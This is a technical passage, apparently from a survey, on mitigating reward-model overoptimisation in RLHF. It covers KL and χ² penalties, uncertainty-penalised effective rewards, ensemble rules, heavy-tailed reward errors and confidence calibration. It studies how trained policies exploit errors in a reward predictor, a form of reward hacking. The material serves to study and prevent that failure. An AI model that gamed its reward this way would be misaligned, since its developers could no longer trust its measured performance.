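The KL term subtracts β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) from the predicted reward of each answer y, so the penalty for making an answer common is larger if the reference policy rarely gives it. This makes sense when people have labelled the reference policy's answers to train the reward predictor. If the reference policy gives an answer once in 1,000 times, a dataset of 1,000 answers will contain about one copy of it, so the predictor will have little evidence about its reward.

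Rarity under the reference policy is a poor guide to reward uncertainty in two cases. First, a rare kind of answer can be well labelled, for example when experts write answers that the model seldom produces and the developer collects thousands of comparisons on them. Second, the predictor can misjudge common answers, perhaps because the comparisons came from a different model whose answers look different. If the reference policy gives an answer 90% of the time, always giving it incurs a KL penalty of only β · log(1/0.9), or about 0.1β, however badly the predictor overrates it.

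Suppose β = 0.5 and a prompt has two possible answers. The common one has π_ref = 0.9 and μ = 1, and the rare one has π_ref = 0.1 and μ = 2. The table shows how often the best policy gives the rare answer, first with a KL penalty alone and then with μ also replaced by μ − σ²/(2β). The derivation below explains this form of penalty.

| σ of common answer | σ of rare answer | Rare answer's share, KL alone | Rare answer's share, KL and uncertainty |
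|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.98 |

With the KL penalty alone, the policy gives the rare answer 45% of the time regardless of the spreads. The uncertainty penalty barely changes this rate when the rare answer is well labelled, but almost eliminates the answer when it is not. In the last row, the common answer is the uncertain one, and the policy stops giving it.

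Zhai and colleagues describe another mismatch between the KL term and an uncertainty penalty. Training estimates the objective from sampled answers, and it will sometimes sample a bad answer that the current policy gives less often than the reference policy does. The log ratio for that answer is negative, so the KL term raises its score, even if the reward predictor already overrates it. KL regularisation still doesn't favour bad answers overall, because the log ratio averaged over the policy's answers is never negative and the bonus only pulls the policy back toward the reference. But an answer's KL penalty changes as the policy changes, while the uncertainty about its reward stays the same.

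### The errors that a KL penalty guards against

A KL penalty is still pessimistic in an exact sense. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that maximising reward with such a penalty is the same as maximising reward against an imagined adversary who can alter the rewards within limits. For a single prompt, the adversary can subtract any amounts Δ(y) for which

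average of exp(Δ(y)/β) under π_ref ≤ 1.

The error that most lowers the reward of a policy π is Δ(y) = β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Its average under π is β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), so the regularised objective equals the policy's worst-case reward. If the predictor's real errors satisfy the condition, the policy's true reward is at least as high as the objective.

In the two-answer example, the adversary lowers the rare answer's reward from 2 to 1.25 and raises the common answer's from 1 to 1.25. The policy then can't increase its expected reward by shifting probability in either direction, so it settles at 45%.

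The condition also means that the adversary can lower any one answer's reward by at most β · log(1/π_ref(y)), which is 1.15 for the rare answer and 0.05 for the common one. These limits don't depend on the labels, so they would be the same even with ten thousand comparisons on the rare answer and none on the common one. A KL penalty is therefore a form of pessimism, but its allowance for error depends only on the reference policy and β.

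### Deriving an effective reward

Hahami and colleagues start instead from the predictor's uncertainty. They assume the predictor gives a probability distribution p over each answer's reward, for example from an ensemble, and ask which single number should replace the reward in the KL-regularised objective. They call this number the effective reward.

The pessimistic version uses another adversary, who can replace p with any distribution q but pays β · KL(q ‖ p) to do so. The effective reward is the smallest value of

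E_q[r] + β · KL(q ‖ p).

The solution takes three steps:

1. Define q\*(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/β)/C, where C = E_p[exp(−r/β)] makes the probabilities add up to one. This distribution shifts p toward low rewards.
2. Taking the logarithm of q\* and averaging over q shows that the adversary's objective equals β · KL(q ‖ q\*) − β · log C.
3. Only the first term depends on q, and its smallest value is zero, when q equals q\*.

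The pessimistic effective reward is therefore −β · log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

The optimistic version treats choosing an answer as Bayesian inference. It defines an event called success with probability exp(r/β), where r is the reward after the developer shifts all rewards so that the highest possible one is zero.

1. Averaging over the uncertain reward gives an answer a probability of success of E_p[exp(r/β)].
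2. By Bayes' rule, with π_ref as the prior, the probability of the answer given success is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · E_p[exp(r/β)].
3. The closed form of the KL-regularised policy is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(effective reward/β). The two match if the effective reward is β · log E_p[exp(r/β)].

One formula covers both versions, with the upper signs for pessimism and the lower signs for optimism:

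effective reward = ∓β · log E_p[exp(∓r/β)].

If p is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average of exp(∓r/β) is exp(∓μ/β + σ²/(2β²)). The effective reward is then exactly μ − σ²/(2β) in the pessimistic case and μ + σ²/(2β) in the optimistic case. For any distribution with mean μ, the pessimistic value is at most μ and the optimistic value is at least μ.

The bonus comes from defining success through exp(r/β), which Bayesian reasoning alone does not require. Averaging the uncertain reward directly gives μ, with no bonus or penalty. Averaging exp(r/β) instead gives a possible high reward more weight than an equally likely low one. This definition of success is only informal for a normal distribution, because a normal distribution has no highest reward.

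### Mean, minimum and variance penalty as special cases

The pessimistic formula connects the three ensemble rules that Coste and colleagues compared. Suppose the ensemble members' scores are equally likely rewards. As β grows, the penalty for changing p keeps the adversary closer to p, and the effective reward approaches the mean score. As β shrinks toward zero, the adversary moves all the probability to the lowest score, and the effective reward approaches that minimum. If the rewards are instead normally distributed, the effective reward is the variance-penalised mean μ − λσ², with λ = 1/(2β).

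The next table applies the formula to answer B from the earlier ensemble example, whose five scores were 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.5 and 3.7.

| β | Exact effective reward | μ − σ²/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| very large | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 1.13 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | −0.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | −6.64 |
| towards 0 | 0.50 | no lower limit |

At β = 1, the variance penalty already gives a value below the ensemble's lowest score. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the ensemble's scores could justify such a value. The variance is high because one member gave a very high score, and under the normal formula this means the true reward could be just as far below the mean. The high score has little effect on the result of the exact formula.

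The two versions first differ by a skew term, κ₃/(6β²), where κ₃ is the average cubed deviation from the mean. Unlike the variance term, it has the same sign under optimism and pessimism. The skew term is positive for B, so leaving it out makes the pessimistic value too low.

Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the normal formula as the default for small ensembles. With five members, the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%, and estimates of skew are worse. The exact formula is also not pessimistic enough on average, because a few scores rarely include the lowest plausible rewards. The normal formula seems safest when β is large compared with σ, where the two formulas agree. When β is small, a developer could at least stop the penalised value from falling below the ensemble's minimum.

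### Two jobs for one coefficient

In this derivation, β sets the strength of both the penalty for moving away from the reference policy and the adversary's penalty for changing the reward distribution. Hahami and colleagues use the same strength for both for simplicity, and note that a developer could set the second to any multiple of the first.

Setting λ = 1/(2β) leaves one less setting to tune, and the direction of the link is sensible. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference and exploit reward errors more, so a stronger uncertainty penalty seems appropriate. The size of λ this gives is harder to defend. Coste and colleagues eliminated overoptimisation with a KL coefficient of 0.01, which would imply λ = 50, but they measured the models' disagreement during training with λ = 0.1. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely chosen λ may compensate for a badly calibrated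 spread. If an ensemble's σ is three times too large, the variance penalty is nine times too large, and λ can't be lowered to correct this if it is fixed at 1/(2β).

They derive the formula without training policies on it, so there is no direct evidence that 1/(2β) works better than a tuned weight. The uncertainty penalty shrinks as labels accumulate, but the KL penalty remains until the developer lowers β.

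### Whether the KL penalty grows fast enough

Even when the labels come from the reference policy, a KL penalty may not rise quickly enough to cover the predictor's errors. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue this in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* from how errors carry over between policies. Let ε be the predictor's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's answers, and let C be the average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over the new policy's answers. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the predictor's average absolute error under the new policy is at most ε√C.

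C is 1 if the policies are identical, and C − 1 is proportional to the χ² divergence, another measure of the distance between them. If a new policy always gives an answer that the reference policy gives one time in a million, then C is a million and the error could be 1,000ε, but the KL divergence is only log(1,000,000), or about 13.8.

Subtracting βC instead of a KL penalty solves this problem. For every policy,

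ε√C − βC ≤ ε²/(4β),

so the penalty covers all but a fixed amount of the possible overestimate. No such limit holds for KL, because the KL divergence is never more than log C, and √C eventually outgrows any multiple of log C. The same difference affects how far the policies can move. If rewards range from 0 to R, KL regularisation can multiply an answer's probability by up to about exp(R/β), while the limit with a χ² penalty is of order 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these are about 22,000 and 11.

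The χ² penalty is also close to a true uncertainty penalty. Suppose people score n of the reference policy's answers, and each score has noise with variance s². About n · π_ref(y) of the scores are for answer y, so the variance of that answer's average score is s²/(n · π_ref(y)). The variance of the policy's estimated average reward is then the sum over y of π(y)² · s²/(n · π_ref(y)), which equals s²C/n.

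This relationship disappears if the labels come from elsewhere. In the two-answer example, combining χ² and KL penalties, each with weight 0.5, reduces the rare answer's share from 0.45 to 0.20, but the share is the same whether σ is 0.3 or 1.5.

### χ² preference optimisation

Huang and colleagues turn this idea into a training method, χPO, by modifying direct preference optimisation (DPO). Instead of training a separate reward model, DPO rearranges the closed form of the KL-regularised policy to express an answer's reward as β · log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. It then trains the policy so that these implied rewards predict the human comparisons. χPO replaces log(z) with z + log(z), where z is π/π_ref, which corresponds to using χ² and KL penalties together.

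The KL part keeps every answer's probability above zero. A χ² penalty alone can reduce an answer's probability to exactly zero, and the policy then no longer determines that answer's reward. The theoretical guarantee is the same for any positive weight on the KL part up to the weight of the χ² part.

With a suitable β, χPO falls short of any comparison policy by an amount of order √(C/n), where n is the number of preference comparisons and C now measures that policy's coverage. The best β depends on the comparison policy, and a default β gives the weaker rate C/√n. DPO's guarantee depends instead on the worst-covered policy that training could produce.

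Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four answers to one prompt. The reference policy gives the first answer with probability 1/2, the second and third with probability 1/(2n) each, and the fourth otherwise. The first answer has a reward of 0.5, either the second or the third has a reward of 1, and the remaining two have a reward of 0. When n is large, a dataset of n comparisons has about a 14% chance of containing neither the second nor the third answer. There is then no way to tell from the data which of them has the reward of 1, and the predictor may pick the wrong one as the best. A cautious policy can still give the first answer and get 0.5.

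The following losses are relative to always giving the first answer, when n = 1,000 and the predictor has picked the wrong answer.

| β | Loss with KL alone | Loss with χ² and KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.145 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

In this example, KL regularisation fails when β is at most 1/(2 log n), which is 0.072. A larger β works fairly well, so the example shows only that β needs careful tuning. Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate construction in which no β is good enough.

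Their experiments also show less sensitivity to tuning. They trained models with one billion parameters on TL;DR summaries, and GPT-4o compared the results with a baseline. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
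| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

DPO collapses with weak regularisation, while χPO still wins about half the time. But the same β imposes a stronger penalty in χPO, so comparing the methods at equal β exaggerates χPO's advantage. Their best results, 56.5% and 55.8%, differ by less than the variation between runs. When Xu and colleagues ran each method with two random seeds, χPO averaged 38.2% on summaries and DPO 37.5%, but on film reviews χPO scored 93.0 and DPO 95.0. The main benefit of the χ² penalty seems to be a wider range of safe settings.

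### Heavy-tailed reward errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a more extreme failure, in which a policy earns a huge predicted reward while its KL divergence stays close to zero. This can happen when the predictor's error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

Suppose a predictor's rewards on the reference policy's answers average zero, and the probability of a reward above t is 1/t³ for large t. A new policy gives answers with predicted rewards above t with probability 10/t, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. This raises the average predicted reward by about 10 or more, since those answers are worth over t each. The cost is roughly

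KL ≈ (10/t) · log((10/t)/(1/t³)).

The KL divergence is about 0.16 for t = 1,000 and about 0.0003 for t = 1,000,000. It approaches zero as t grows, while the average reward still rises by at least 10. If the rewards were normal with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 50.

When the true reward is not heavy-tailed, a policy this close to the reference policy can't earn much more true reward than the reference policy does, so the whole gain in predicted reward is error. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist for any heavy-tailed error, but they don't show that training would find them. They also prove that choosing answers whose predicted reward exceeds a high threshold leads to a similar result under somewhat stronger assumptions, so the problem is not limited to KL regularisation.

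Errors in predicted reward are safe if they have no heavy tails and are independent of the true reward. The KL-regularised policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by exp(predicted reward/β). When predicted reward is true reward plus an independent error, this factor equals exp(true reward/β) times exp(error/β), so lowering β favours answers with higher true reward.

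Existing reward models appear to be safe by this condition. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores a 7-billion-parameter reward model gave to 16,000 texts from a chat model were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring text they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain only about 0.02 in predicted reward. But the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and the distribution of scores is only indirect evidence about the distribution of errors.

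The assumption that the predictor's error is independent of true reward is less plausible than the assumption that the error is light-tailed. Suppose true reward is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the predictor is exact except on answers whose true reward is between −1 and 1, where its error has a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero and have no heavy tail, but nearly all the highest predicted rewards go to these mediocre answers. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues observed.

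An uncertainty penalty can help with extreme errors if the ensemble's members don't share them. If one of five members gives an answer a score of s and the others give it zero, the mean is 0.2s and the variance is 0.16s². If the penalty is λ times the variance, with λ = 1, the penalised score is negative once s exceeds 1.25.

### Training without a KL penalty

Xu and colleagues tested whether a pessimistic reward model makes the KL penalty unnecessary. They trained policies with PPO on an ordinary reward model and on a PET model, which they had adjusted to reduce scores that the comparisons didn't support. The table shows the percentage of each policy's summaries that a language model preferred to human ones, and the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy.

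| Reward model | With KL penalty: wins / divergence | Without KL penalty: wins / divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2 / 9.2 | 7.2 / 192.6 |
| PET | 36.0 / 11.6 | 40.8 / 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, the ordinary reward model produced a very poor policy, while the PET model produced a slightly better one than either regularised run. The PET policy's KL divergence from the reference policy was 114, so a policy can move far from the reference without overoptimisation. Adding the KL penalty to PET reduced its win rate by nearly five points, which Xu and colleagues attribute to too much pessimism.

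The best PET run scored 40.8%, close to the 40.2% for ordinary KL-regularised PPO. When the language model compared the two policies' summaries directly, it preferred PET's 57.2% of the time. These results support replacing the KL penalty with a pessimistic reward model, but they come from small models and one KL coefficient, 0.05. Xu and colleagues also argue that adding a KL penalty would weaken their theoretical guarantee, but this wouldn't necessarily worsen performance, because the guarantee limits only the worst case.

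In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) restrict the policy to behaviour that appears in the reward model's training data. Their method, behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), gives the reward model a second output that predicts which token (a word or piece of a word) would come next in that data. If the policy chooses a token with no support in the data, BSPO gives that choice the lowest possible value. It leaves the rewards of supported tokens unchanged.

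To check whether unsupported tokens indicate unreliable rewards, they compared the reward model's preferences with those of a larger gold model. The two models agreed on 75.9% of pairs when the answers contained only supported tokens, and on 58.1% when some tokens were unsupported. During ordinary PPO training, unsupported tokens became much more frequent as overoptimisation began.

They then trained a language model with 7 billion parameters against reward models of three sizes. BSPO reached the highest gold score with all three, and its score kept rising during training. Most of the other methods overoptimised, including ensembles of four reward models that took the minimum reward or applied a variance penalty. Across several values of β, policies trained with a KL penalty began to overoptimise while they were still closer to the reference policy than BSPO's policies were.

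BSPO bases support on the labelled data, so it handles answers that are rare under the reference policy but well represented in that data. It helps less with answers that are common but misjudged. For example, the lists that Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles overrated appeared in the training data, so BSPO would count their tokens as supported. Dai and colleagues also note that an unfamiliar kind of prompt may have no supported answer.

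### Reasons to keep a KL penalty

The strongest reason to keep KL regularisation is that it limits the damage from errors that don't show up in any measure of spread. If the rare answer in the two-answer example is really worth −1, and σ is 0.1 for both answers, the uncertainty penalty only lowers the rare answer's score from 2 to 1.99. A policy without KL regularisation would therefore always give the rare answer and earn −1. With β = 0.5, the policy gives the rare answer 45% of the time and earns an average of 0.10. With β = 2, it gives the rare answer 15% of the time and earns an average of 0.69, which is still less than the reference policy's 0.80.

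The KL penalty protects best against policies that concentrate on very rare answers. A shift in style may add little KL divergence. If a reference policy uses lists in 8% of its answers, a policy that uses them in half can have a KL divergence of only 0.61, far below the 9.2 in the regularised run by Xu and colleagues. A penalty weak enough to permit useful changes would probably permit this shift too.

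The reference policy also contains information that the reward predictor may lack. It learned grammar, facts and a suitable tone from examples, while the comparisons used to train the reward predictor cover only the differences that people happened to judge. Zhai and colleagues treat the KL penalty as regularisation from the examples and the uncertainty penalty as regularisation from the reward model. Their KL term has its own coefficient and uses the squared log ratio, so the penalty can't become a bonus for an individual answer.

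In online learning, KL regularisation can make the greedy choice efficient, but it can also cancel the exploration bonuses that optimistic methods rely on.

A developer who uses an uncertainty penalty can often use a weaker KL penalty alongside it, as Coste and colleagues did in their tests. Xu and colleagues found that a KL coefficient of 0.05 lowered PET's win rate, but they didn't report results for a smaller coefficient. A weaker KL penalty might have given PET some protection against undetected errors while reducing its win rate less.

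## Choosing the confidence level

A developer who uses the lower confidence bound μ − kσ has to choose k. Proofs often require k above 10, while one of the most common practical rules, taking the lowest score from an ensemble of five reward models, amounts to a k of about 1.2. Most of the difference comes from how many estimates the bound has to cover at once.

### One estimate or all of them

If the uncertainty about an answer's reward is normally distributed, there is a 5% chance that the true reward is below μ − 1.64σ. Setting k = 1.64 therefore gives 95% one-sided confidence. The multiplier k is 1.28 for 90% confidence, 2.33 for 99%, and 3.09 for 99.9%.

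These figures apply to a single answer that the developer picks without looking at the estimates. Among 1,000 answers with independent errors, about 50 will have a true reward below their 95% bound, and a policy trained to find high lower bounds will tend to pick those 50. To make all 1,000 bounds hold at once with 95% probability, the developer can divide the 5% chance of failure equally among them, which raises k to 3.9, or to 5.3 for a million answers.

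The confidence ellipsoid that Hu and colleagues use in PDS covers every possible behaviour at once. Its multiplier is

α = √ν + r_max · √(2 log(1/δ) + d log(1 + N/(νd))),

for d features and N labels. When label noise has a standard deviation of 1, α plays the same role as k. The table shows its value for ν = r_max = 1.

| Features d | Labels N | δ | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 16.7 |
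| 100 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 16.9 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 8.2 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 4.6 |

The choice between 95% and 99.9% confidence has little effect on α compared with the number of features and the requirement that the bound hold everywhere. Reducing the allowed chance of failure δ from 0.05 to 0.001 adds only 0.2 to α, while going from one feature to 100 adds 12. With 100 features, the term containing d is about 240, whereas the term containing δ is 6 at δ = 0.05 and 14 at δ = 0.001.

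A multiplier this large can make the penalised labels useless. Suppose each of 100 kinds of behaviour has its own feature and ten of the 1,000 labels. The penalty is then 16.7/√11, or about 5, on a reward that can't exceed 1, so PDS would assign everything a reward of zero. Because α grows with the number of labels, each kind of behaviour would need about 720 labels, or 72,000 in total, before PDS gave even a perfect one a positive reward. The guarantee is correct, but it mainly describes how fast the loss shrinks as labels accumulate.

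When there are few options, a developer can use a multiplier k that grows with the number of options instead of the number of features. *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh, 2023) compares the two. The feature-based multiplier is smaller only when the number of features is less than the logarithm of the number of options. With 100 features, this requires more than e^100 options, or about 10^43. Best-of-n sampling from 1,000 answers has far fewer, so a k of about 4 is enough. Training a policy over all possible answers can involve more, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^47 ten-word answers.

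Large-sample theory offers another way to avoid loose constants. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) uses the distribution that the parameter estimates approach as labels accumulate to derive a lower bound for best-of-n sampling. The resulting policy's loss shrinks like 1/√n, but the stated confidence level is only approximate when labels are few.

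### The multiplier hidden in an ensemble minimum

Taking the lowest score in an ensemble seems to avoid the choice of k, and Coste and colleagues count the lack of a setting to tune as a major advantage of this rule. But the number of members sets k implicitly. Hu and colleagues quote a standard approximation for the expected minimum of L normally distributed scores:

μ − Φ⁻¹((L − π/8)/(L − π/4 + 1)) · σ,

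where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations. The table gives the implied multiplier. It also shows how often the true reward would be below every member's score if the true reward behaved like one more draw from the same distribution. That probability is 1/(L + 1), because each of the L + 1 values is equally likely to be the lowest.

| Members | Implied k | Chance that the true reward is below the minimum |
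|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.88 | 25% |
| 5 | 1.19 | 17% |
| 10 | 1.56 | 9% |
| 20 | 1.88 | 5% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1% |

Under the minimum rule, a developer who doubles an ensemble from five members to ten to estimate uncertainty better also makes the policy more cautious. To compare ensemble sizes fairly, the developer would have to use μ − kσ with k fixed. Coste and colleagues found a noticeable improvement from three members to four but little difference between four and five. For the minimum rule, this comparison mixes the effect of better estimates with that of a larger penalty.

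The confidence levels in the table are also too high. They are based on the assumption that the ensemble members differ from each other as much as they differ from the truth, which is false when all the members share an error.

### Why k and λ are on different scales

Changing the units of reward changes the relative strength of the penalty λσ² but not of kσ. If a developer multiplies every reward by 10, μ and σ both grow tenfold, so μ − kσ ranks the answers as before. The variance σ² grows a hundredfold, so λσ² becomes ten times larger relative to the mean.

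Suppose answer A has a mean of 1.0 and a spread of 0.2, while answer B has a mean of 1.2 and a spread of 0.6. With λ = 0.5, A scores 0.98 and B scores 1.02, so the rule picks B. If the developer multiplies the rewards by 10, A scores 8 and B scores −6, so the rule picks A. To keep the original ranking, the developer would have to divide λ by 10.

A published value of λ therefore applies only to rewards on the same scale. Coste and colleagues got their best results in best-of-n sampling with λ = 0.5 and used 0.1 in one of their PPO tests. They found that most reasonable values worked well, but another reward model could need a very different range. The multiplier k is easier to reuse across reward models, though it still depends on the accuracy of σ.

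The default λ = 1/(2β), which Hahami and colleagues derive from the KL-regularised objective, adapts to the scale of the rewards. If rewards grow tenfold, the KL coefficient β must also grow tenfold to produce the same policy, so λ falls to a tenth. The default is equivalent to k = σ/(2β), so it matches 95% confidence only for answers whose spread σ is about 3.3β. With β = 0.1, an answer with a spread of 0.1 has k = 0.5, and one with a spread of 1 has k = 5.

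The formula fixes λ, so the default needs a well-calibrated reward model. Hahami and colleagues point out that ordinary comparison labels make calibration harder, because a 51% preference and a 99% preference can produce the same label. They suggest recording the annotator's confidence and training with the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes. The usual logarithmic loss is also lowest on average when the predicted probabilities are correct, so the richer labels would probably help more than the change of loss.

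### Penalties from small ensembles

The relative error of a variance estimated from K members is about √(2/(K − 1)) if their scores are normally distributed. This is 71% for five members and 47% for ten, and reducing it to 20% takes 51 members.

With five members, the estimated spread will be between 0.42 and 1.54 times the true spread 90% of the time. A developer who sets k = 1.64 is therefore in effect applying a multiplier between 0.7 and 2.5 to the true spread, varying from answer to answer. Training makes this worse by favouring answers whose spread is underestimated, just as it favours answers whose mean is overestimated.

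A larger k can make up for the noise in the spread. If the true reward behaves like one more draw from the members' distribution, the standard formula for predicting a new observation gives a 95% lower bound at k = 2.3 for five members and 1.9 for ten.

A variance penalty can push an answer's score below every member's score, either when one member gives a very high score, as in the earlier example with five models, or when the members split into two groups. Hahami and colleagues illustrate the second case with ten reward models, eight of which give an answer a high reward and two a low one. Suppose the eight scores are 1 and the two are −1. The mean is 0.6, and the variance, estimated by dividing by K − 1, is 0.71. The table compares the variance penalty σ²/(2β) with the exact pessimistic value, −β · log(average of exp(−r/β)).

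| β | Mean minus σ²/(2β) | Exact pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | −0.11 | −0.23 |
| 0.2 | −1.18 | −0.68 |
| 0.1 | −2.96 | −0.84 |

At β = 0.1, the variance penalty gives the answer a score of −2.96, although no member scored it below −1. If all ten members scored another answer −1.5, the variance penalty would rank that answer higher, even though every member rates it as bad and eight of the ten rate the first answer as good. The exact formula would sensibly rank the first answer higher.

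At larger values of β, the variance penalty is slightly too weak because it doesn't account for how unusually far the two low scores are from the rest. If the penalised value couldn't fall below the lowest member's score, it would be −1 at β = 0.1. The standard-deviation penalty is much less extreme here. With k = 1.64 it gives −0.78, and it falls below the lowest score only when k exceeds 1.9.

### Setting k from the gap in predicted reward

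Hu and colleagues found it hard to choose k separately for each task, so PDS calculates it from the data:

k = a · max(m₀ − m₁, 0)/(|m₀| + ε),

where m₀ is the average predicted reward of the labelled data, m₁ is the average predicted reward of the unlabelled data, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They used a = 25 in all their experiments. PDS subtracts kσ from the lowest of ten predictions, so the total multiplier is about 1.6 higher than k.

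If the labelled data average 0.8 and the unlabelled data 0.6, then k is 6.3 and the total is about 7.8. If the unlabelled average is 0.78, k is only 0.6. If it is 0.8 or higher, k is zero and only the ensemble minimum remains. The rule therefore moves towards labels of zero when the unlabelled data look poor and towards plain prediction when they look good, which fits the earlier results on Hopper and Walker2d.

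However, the rule depends on the predictions that the penalty is supposed to correct. If the predictor wrongly gives 0.95 to recordings of thrown plates, these recordings raise m₁ and lower k. The labels are therefore least pessimistic when the predictor overrates the unlabelled data most.

The rule also depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. Adding 10 to every reward in the 0.8 and 0.6 example lowers k from 6.3 to about 0.5. This is tolerable when zero is the lowest possible reward, as in PDS. But comparisons determine rewards only up to an added constant, so the rule's choice of k would be arbitrary for a reward model trained on them.

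*UNIQ* (2026), another offline method, also uses statistics of held-out data to choose its penalty multiplier separately for each task. A second adjustment makes its value estimates more conservative in unfamiliar situations and less conservative in familiar ones.

### Tuning on held-out labels

The most direct way to choose k is to train a policy with each candidate value and compare their true rewards, but in offline learning the developer has no new rewards to compare. Comparing the policies by predicted mean would favour k = 0, since the policy trained with k = 0 maximises it. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (2023) describes the choice of such settings as an open question because offline learning has no natural validation criterion.

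An expert could compare the policies by scoring new behaviour from each, but this takes many scores. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, detecting a difference of 0.05 between two policies at two standard errors takes about 800 scores for each. The expert in the plate example has scored only 50 recordings in total. These scores would often be more useful for refitting the predictor than for comparing the policies.

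Coste and colleagues could compare many settings because their gold reward model supplied unlimited true scores, which a developer who relies on human judgement doesn't have. An agent that keeps acting continues to receive true rewards, which it can use to adjust the penalty. *Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adjusts the penalty during training and argues that no fixed value can be best, because the amount of overestimation is random and changes over time. In its tests, learning the penalty beat every fixed value, although the best fixed values sometimes came close.

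Checking the bounds themselves against held-out labels takes fewer resources. *RewardUQ* turns the bounds on two rewards into bounds on the probability that people prefer one answer to the other. If answer a has a reward of 2 ± 0.5 and answer b has 1 ± 0.5, the probability that people prefer a is at least sigmoid(1.5 − 1.5) = 50% and at most sigmoid(2.5 − 0.5) = 88%. The calibration error is how far the observed preference rate falls outside such bounds, averaged across groups of similar pairs. If people chose a in only 45% of such cases, the lower bound would be too high by 5 percentage points.

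A very large k makes the calibration error zero, because the bounds then allow almost any probability. *RewardUQ* therefore also counts the pairs whose reward intervals don't overlap and checks whether people preferred the answer with the higher predicted reward. A developer could choose the smallest k that keeps the calibration error low, so that the bounds separate as many pairs as possible. The comparison in *RewardUQ* suggests that this tuning has limited value, since the size of the reward model and the model it started from mattered most.

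### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration uses held-out labels to set k without assuming that errors are normal. For each of n held-out items, the developer computes

(predicted mean − expert's score)/spread,

sorts the results and uses the one at position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, as k. If a new item comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its score will be at least μ − kσ with probability 1 − δ or more. The method also corrects the scale of the spread. If every σ is three times too large, k comes out three times smaller.

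With 50 held-out scores and δ = 0.1, k is the 46th smallest score. With δ = 0.01, k would be the 51st smallest, which doesn't exist, so the method can't give a finite bound. A 99% bound needs at least 99 held-out scores, however good the predictor is.

The guarantee holds on average for items like the held-out ones, but a policy is trained to produce answers with unusually high lower bounds. If none of the held-out recordings shows a thrown plate, the predictor's errors about thrown plates have no effect on k. The bound also covers the expert's score, including label noise, so k can stay large even when the predictor estimates the average reward almost exactly.

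*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) used three preference datasets to test how well different uncertainty estimates identify reliable reward predictions. Ensembles and standard conformal intervals both helped, but inconsistently across datasets.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentCP-DPO*, apply conformal calibration to comparisons. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a pilot policy with DPO on part of the labelled comparisons.
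2. Use the remaining comparisons to build prediction sets that contain people's actual choice at least 95% of the time, for example.
3. Convert each prediction set into a set of plausible reward differences.
4. Train the final policy on new pairs without labels, using the worst plausible reward difference for each pair.

The third step needs a second failure rate, such as 20%. If 5% of choices overall fall outside their prediction sets, then at most 20% of pairs can have a 25% or higher chance of this happening. For the remaining pairs, if the set contains only "a beats b", then a wins with probability at least 75%, so the reward difference is at least log 3, or about 1.1. If the set contains both outcomes, any difference is plausible.

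The conversion assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. If the model's probabilities are off by 5 percentage points on average, the guaranteed maximum failure rate in this example rises from 20% to 40%. Liu and colleagues also prove that the uncertainty sets can leave a bias in the policy that more unlabelled pairs won't remove.

The measured benefit is small. In tests with an 8-billion-parameter language model, the method predicted 66.6% of pairwise preferences correctly, compared with 66.5% for ordinary DPO. Its prediction sets were 2.8% smaller at the same requested confidence. The experiments provide better evidence for the method's calibration than for any large improvement in the policy.

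### Confidence over many rounds

If a learner recomputes its bounds after every choice, each round is another chance for a bound to fail. In the bandit analysis by Sentenac and colleagues, if each round's bounds fail with probability at most δ, the probability that any bound fails during T rounds is at most Tδ. They therefore suggest δ = 1/T², which makes this probability at most 1/T.

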